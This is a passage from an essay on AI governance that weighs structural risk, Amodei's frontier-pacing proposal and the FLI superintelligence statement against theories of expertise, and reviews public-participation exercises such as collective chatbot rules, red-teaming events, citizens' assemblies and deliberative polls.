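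Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued for the structural category in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Most discussion at the time was about misuse and accidents, which they thought drew attention to the last step in a chain of causes, such as a malicious person or a faulty machine. Their example was an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. An inquiry that looked only for a technical fault could recommend turning the emergency braking back on without addressing these pressures.

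AI could also do structural harm when nothing malfunctions and nobody misuses it. For example, if better sensors and data analysis let one nuclear power locate another's missiles, the second might fear losing them in a surprise attack and be tempted to fire first.

One objection to the word "structural" is that it presents decisions about power and the economy as background conditions. Somebody at Uber decided what the engineers had to demonstrate and by when, and officials in Arizona decided to allow such tests on public roads. Saying that competition caused the crash makes these decisions sound like events nobody controlled. It also helps a chief executive who wants to claim that the market left no choice.

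In reply, Zwetsloot and Dafoe could say that they introduced the category to bring more people's decisions into view, because governments can change the incentives that companies face. A structural explanation also doesn't have to excuse anyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers of AI worse, but adds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The reply works for writers who, like Karpf, don't use incentives to excuse anyone. The objection still applies to a risk register that lists "competitive pressure" without listing who could reduce it.

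Collins and Evans can account for part of this. Whether commercial pressure contributed to a crash is a factual question, and sociologists who interview the engineers can help to answer it. On Collins and Evans's view, an inquiry made up only of engineers has made a technical mistake about which experts it needs. But its members may never discover the mistake, because they will collect sensor records and not ask for the minutes of management meetings. Wynne's warning therefore applies from the start of the inquiry, before there are any findings to dispute. Even a complete list of causes would not determine which to remove, since a better brake costs the company money and a rule against hasty testing may slow the whole industry.

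### Pace and the burden of proof

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would require them to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. It would also slow the growth of those models' abilities and limit how quickly the companies could use AI to build better AI. He opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely.

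Machine-learning researchers can help judge only the last of these, although their opinion of it matters a great deal. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable, and considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Further research might settle their disagreement about how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers, but it cannot settle what counts as acceptable risk, on which they also disagree.

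The limit on using AI to build AI would be a waiting period. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Suppose that testers find half of a model's serious faults in 14 days, 80 per cent in 60 and 85 per cent in 90. Specialists could measure such a curve from past models. A legislature could then see that testers find far fewer faults in the last 30 days than in the first 14, but it would still have to decide whether finding them is worth delaying medical research by a month. This choice is easy to make openly and in advance because everyone can understand a month's delay.

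Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. Part of this charge is a question of fact. If complying with the law cost every company $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the income of a company that earns $50 billion, and all the income of one that earns $50 million. Economists can estimate the real costs and which companies would have to pay them.

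Some of Amodei's proposals make the charge less convincing. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and says companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company looking for protection would normally want the opposite, though large companies could still bear the costs of such rules more easily than small ones. Even if Sacks is right about who gains, that does not show the danger is small, since a rule can help the leading companies and still be necessary. People without technical knowledge are entitled to ask who benefits from a proposal, but they need a different kind of evidence to decide whether it is necessary.

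The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, puts the burden of proof on developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Suppose that 60 out of 100 relevant specialists think a company could build such a system safely and 40 do not. The *Statement* would keep the ban in force because there is no broad consensus, whereas Amodei's plan would let companies continue at a slower pace unless an assessment or a test found something alarming. The outcomes differ because the two proposals place the burden of proof differently. Deciding where to place it means choosing which mistake would be worse, and a country can make that choice before it consults any specialists.

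The two conditions look very much like Collins and Evans's two phases, but the *Statement* gives specialists a veto. In their later work, Collins and Evans let a government overrule a scientific consensus as long as it does so openly. The *Statement* would not let a government go ahead without scientific consensus, however much the public wanted it to. Collins and Evans could still accept this veto if voters had chosen it, much as elected governments have chosen to let central banks set interest rates.

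Wynne would find the first condition less purely scientific than it looks. "Safely" has no meaning until somebody says how much risk is tolerable, and specialists who agreed on a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe might still disagree about whether to call it safe. Because the *Statement* says "will be done" rather than "could be done", scientists would also have to predict how companies and governments will behave, as well as whether a safe design exists. Somebody would have to choose the scientists, too. Yoshua Bengio signed the *Statement* and leads both of the international panels that might report such a consensus, so opponents would probably question the report. The second condition is no more precise, since it does not specify whose public has to agree or how to measure that agreement.

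### Choices that change the verdict

Collins and Evans's division of labour works well for setting the length of a waiting period, the tolerable rate of false reports and the burden of proof. People can state these choices in ordinary language before measurement starts, and specialists can then apply them. The division works less well for deciding what counts as deception, as a well-protected system or as research on capabilities. Those choices recur during the work, as Wynne expected, and there are too many for citizens to debate them all.

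One way to find the choices that matter is to check whether a model passes under each definition. Take the model that said something false in 0.5 per cent of tasks, or 3.5 per cent if omissions count. If the limit is 5 per cent, the model passes either way, and the testers need only report which definition they used. If the limit is 1 per cent, the definition determines whether the company may release the model. The testers should then send the question back to whoever set the limit, who should not be someone waiting to release the model.

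This method fails when the testers have not thought of the alternative definition, or when nobody has tried to exploit the rule yet. A perplexity limit is especially vulnerable, because companies would keep inventing training methods that nobody foresaw when agreeing to it. Legislators have the same problem with any law, and they leave unforeseen cases to judges, who consider what the law was for and publish their reasons. A judge of AI limits would need specialists to explain what a new training method does, but could not rule consistently unless the people who set the limit had also said what they wanted it to prevent.

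## What people without specialist knowledge have added to AI decisions

Since 2023, companies, universities and civic groups have asked thousands of people with no specialist knowledge of AI how models should behave and how governments should respond to them. Collins and Evans would expect these people to contribute values and leave the facts to specialists. Wynne would expect many of them to dispute the questions themselves, if the organisers gave them the chance. Jasanoff would ask who was accountable to the participants afterwards.

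### How a chatbot should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants were chosen to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements, and Anthropic trained a model on the ones that won broad support. These public rules shared about half their ideas with the company's existing rules, but put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. The model did as well in language and mathematics as one trained on the company's rules, and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the rules for its commercial models. The public supplied the values and specialists turned them into a working model, much as Collins and Evans would recommend.

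OpenAI did something similar in 2025 with its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

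Four answers can be paired in six ways. If the 80 per cent figure counts pairs, a typical participant disagreed with the model on slightly more than one of the six, while somebody ranking at random would have disagreed on an average of three. But the model was trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training and not from the Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content but did not adopt participants' preference for letting its models tailor such content to particular audiences. It reasoned that participants had judged one conversation at a time, without considering mass persuasion. This is a fair point, since ten million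 leaflets aimed at young farmers might sway an election even if a single one does little harm. But participants could have considered this danger if someone had told them about it, and OpenAI did not go back to them with its final proposals.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes, and that people from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI published its reasons and its data, which provides some of the accountability Jasanoff wants. But participants had no way to appeal, and a dissatisfied user could only switch to another chatbot. A company ran the political phase, which Collins and Evans had assumed would belong to citizens who could vote out a government.

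In both exercises, the companies decided that people would judge a chatbot's conduct. Residents and community groups in Montréal had more control over the question. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations contributed 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive. The project condensed these into six criteria, which participants used to compare 37,710 pairs of images. Researchers then adjusted an image generator to match the participants' preferences.

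At a later workshop, residents made 2,100 judgements comparing the adjusted model with the original. They preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Residents had no preference in more than half of all cases, which a developer could hide by truthfully reporting that they preferred the adjusted model in 70 per cent of the decided cases. Discussion brought people closer together on some criteria but did not end their disagreements. The groups had supplied the standard for judging the images as well as their opinions of them, which is the role in framing that Wynne wants citizens to have.

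### Finding faults and missing them

In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from leading companies misbehave. Most had chosen to attend the convention, so they were not a representative sample of the public. A smaller event in Tulsa's Greenwood district in February 2024 focused more on working together and on uses that mattered in Black people's lives.

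If someone gets a chatbot to give the wrong date for an election, other people can type the same words and see whether it happens again, so they don't need to know the tester's qualifications. This fits Collins and Evans's scheme badly, because the tester may have neither training nor long experience. Collins and Evans could reply that the tester is only a witness, and that specialists still have to find out why the failure happened and how common it is. A testing event where everyone is trying to cause failures cannot show how common they are.

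Participants also raised concerns that testing could not settle. One community college student suspected that companies wanted people's data more than their feedback. A developer who collects only faulty answers will have no way to record that suspicion, much as the regulators in Wynne's account had no way to record a complaint about overconfident seed companies.

Outsiders have continued to test models in more organised ways. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that the project's Weval tests found failures that conventional methods missed, and that the tests influenced how companies tuned their models in 2025. This is the organiser's own account, and it would be more convincing if a company named a change it had made because of the tests.

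Some kinds of failure are much easier for users to notice than others. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios illustrating 12 kinds of failure and assigned them to participants at random. In one, a user asks Waso for a nut-free recipe and it suggests a cereal that contains nuts. In another, it answers a student's question with long extracts from a paywalled newspaper article.

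Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in an answer, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, for instance in how developers had collected their data. This is roughly what Collins and Evans would predict, since using a chatbot gives people experience of its answers but not of how it was built. But the second kind of failure is hard for anyone to classify. The researchers moved the newspaper scenario to the category of problematic data collection only after consulting eight specialists. A professor of computer science who has never seen a company's training data may know little more about it than a student does.

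Lay people can also suggest remedies. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) gave participants stories, set five years in the future, about harm that AI might do through the news media. Each participant read three stories and, for each, named four people or organisations and said what each should do. The ten types of harm attracted an average of 48 proposals each, which implies about 40 participants. The researchers merged duplicates and removed some proposals, leaving 228. A second group of lay people rated how far they agreed with these proposals and how urgent the proposals were.

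Most of the proposals were about who should act, which is largely a matter of values. But the researchers had already made some political choices. One of them replaced three of the ten highest-scoring harms, including changes to people's jobs and the monopolisation of opinion, with others that seemed more open to policy. The researchers also set aside proposals that were not policies, such as asking families to intervene when a relative became addicted to AI-generated content, and discussed them separately. Someone who thinks governments should break up media monopolies might reasonably ask why the monopolisation of opinion was less open to policy than sensationalism, which stayed on the list.

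### Forty citizens in French-speaking Switzerland

A citizens' assembly gives people more time and, if its organisers allow it, more say over the agenda. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met for four days in November 2025. EPFL, a Swiss federal technical university, organised it with the University of Geneva. They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 (about one in 40 of the people invited) were willing and free to attend.

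The organisers chose 40 of the volunteers by a lottery weighted to match the population in age, sex, education and political views. This corrected some of the imbalance, as 49 per cent of the volunteers had been to university, compared with 37.5 per cent of the final group. The lottery could not correct for everyone in it being willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

Demoscan, an association that specialises in citizens' assemblies, designed the process. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, who helped organise the event, gave the introductory lecture. Two members of the Swiss parliament and a speaker from the technology organisation CH++ also took part. The participants then chose the issues themselves, identifying eight groups and later narrowing them to five. They finished with 20 proposals.

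Several of the proposals reflected values, such as a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. In others, the participants raised the question of how much of life should involve AI at all, which a risk assessment would have missed. They wanted more money for sports clubs, theatres and scout groups, so that people would go on meeting in person. This is good evidence for Wynne's view that people will redefine an issue when they have the chance.

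The assembly also proposed a label to guarantee that a person had made something, perhaps using a secure digital signature. A signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the signer wrote the text or copied it from a chatbot. Citizens are entitled to say that they want to know what people made, but whether any label could show this is a technical question, as Collins and Evans would insist.

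Participants also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as one possible recipient. This may well have been their sincere view, since 57 per cent of people in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and only 10 per cent trusted technology companies. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But they could not easily have noticed what a lecture left out, and a sceptic will discount advice to fund the university that hosted the assembly, lectured at it and helped to pay for it.

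By the end, participants reported a more favourable view of AI on average. They devoted none of their 20 proposals to keeping very powerful systems under control, although 63 per cent of survey respondents had been very or extremely concerned about this. Their opening statement did ask for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. EPFL describes the results as a working basis for academic and political discussion, so nobody is obliged to respond to them.

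### How opinions change after a briefing

Deliberative polls measure such changes more systematically. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them a briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran one with Meta in November 2025 on glasses that use AI to process and record what the wearer sees. The 319 participants were a representative sample of Americans, and a control group answered the same surveys without taking part. The participants' answers changed as follows:

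| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on my life | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| The glasses should always be watching and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| I should control when the glasses watch and record | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| There should be no rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% |

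Opposition to glasses that make their own decisions rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent, much more than support fell, partly because many participants had begun with no opinion. By the end, participants had learned more and thought better of AI, but they also objected more firmly to the uses they disliked, which counts against the deficit model.

The more favourable view of AI in general is harder to interpret. Opinion of AI improved in all ten national samples in Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. *Science and Technology*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), reports a similar result from a controlled experiment, in which people who had learned about particular uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it.

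The effect therefore seems real, but people may have learned facts that removed unfounded fears, or the briefings may have made AI look better than it is. Meta sells AI glasses, but an advisory committee vetted the briefing for the 2025 forum and supplied many of the experts, which is some protection. A better test would give half the participants a briefing written by a company and the other half one written by its critics. If both halves became more favourable to AI, it would be much harder to attribute the change to the company's influence.

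The same month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks, and were open to medical or financial uses if they could approve an action before the agent completed it. These are clear values that an engineer could apply. But the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the forum's subjects as "complex questions the AI industry is considering". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted, but no changes that any company made in response.

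### Where the public and experts differ

Most members of the public never receive a briefing, and their opinions are a long way from those of people who work on AI. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 5,410 American adults alongside one of 1,013 experts, whom it had found through AI conferences:

| Opinion | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
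| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| The government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

The differences are not a good measure of public ignorance. Both groups could be right about personal benefit, because someone with a career in AI probably stands to gain more than a bookkeeper. Whether AI will have a positive effect on the country depends on how much weight people give to cheaper goods, lost jobs and better medicine. How many jobs will be lost is a factual question, but one for labour economists, and publishing a conference paper on image recognition does not make someone part of that core-set. The two groups hardly differed on regulation, where a government might have expected experts to be more relaxed.

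Public worries also overlap with those of specialists in AI risk. In the Swiss survey, people were most concerned about malicious uses such as cyberattacks (81 per cent) and about deepfakes and disinformation (77 per cent). Both were also among the top risks for Saeri and colleagues' Delphi experts. But the Swiss questionnaire did not ask people to rate two structural risks on the experts' list, competition between developers and the concentration of power. Such surveys may show little public concern about structural risks because their writers leave those risks out.

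In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The sample was not representative, and people who think a machine could decide better may still not want it to. Even so, the finding is awkward for all sides of the third-wave debate, because Collins and Evans, Wynne and Jasanoff all assume that people want political decisions to be made by themselves or by someone they elected. The Swiss participants did want that, and they summed up their view of AI as "good servant, bad master".

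### Cost, knowledge and influence

A serious objection to participation is how much time and work it takes. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. Even without AI, the Swiss assembly took 160 days of citizens' time to produce 20 proposals, which is far too slow for every small choice in a safety test. OpenAI tried to save labour by having a model look for patterns in people's rankings and suggest changes to its Spec. A researcher reading the responses noticed how participants wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the model had missed. OpenAI also concedes that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate. It is more practical to hold assemblies only for the few choices that change a test's verdict.

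The objection that people lack knowledge is stronger for some questions than for others. It is a good reason not to let an assembly decide whether a digital signature can detect AI-written text, but a weak reason not to let it decide whether companies should label such text. People can also say that they don't know, as 27 per cent did in the Swiss survey when asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI.

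Organised interests can capture a consultation more easily when its organisers invite stakeholders than when they choose participants by lot. In 2026 the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reported on a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders, whose recommendations included a citizens' assembly. A lobby group can get itself invited to such a meeting but cannot arrange for its members to be selected by lot, though it can still influence what happens after an assembly ends.

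Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2024 on the use of algorithms in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* describes how industry pressure affected negotiations over the law in 2025, although consumer groups had strongly supported keeping its protections. In October that year, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the law's proposals in a deliberative poll, with 340 others as controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

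The same month, Governor Jared Polis assembled a working group to rewrite the law. The group consisted of experts from industry and from civil rights and privacy organisations, met behind closed doors and reached unanimous agreement in March 2026 (Schwent, *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law no longer imposes a specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). It also drops the requirement that companies using such systems carry out lengthy impact assessments.

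The working group may have known more about algorithms than the people in the poll, and not all of its members represented industry. But knowledge of algorithms cannot settle how much protection a rejected tenant should have. The group had influence because the governor had given it a task, as one would expect from Jasanoff's account of expertise.

Consultation can have an effect if someone in power agrees beforehand to respond to it. The Irish parliament did so before a citizens' assembly considered abortion in 2016 and 2017, and a referendum changed the constitution in 2018. Ireland may now try the same with AI. In late 2024 a jury of 24 people, convened by an organisation of patients, scientists and industry, called for strong regulation of AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In June 2026 a parliamentary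 committee recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unlike the Swiss participants, its members might be entitled to a reply from the government.
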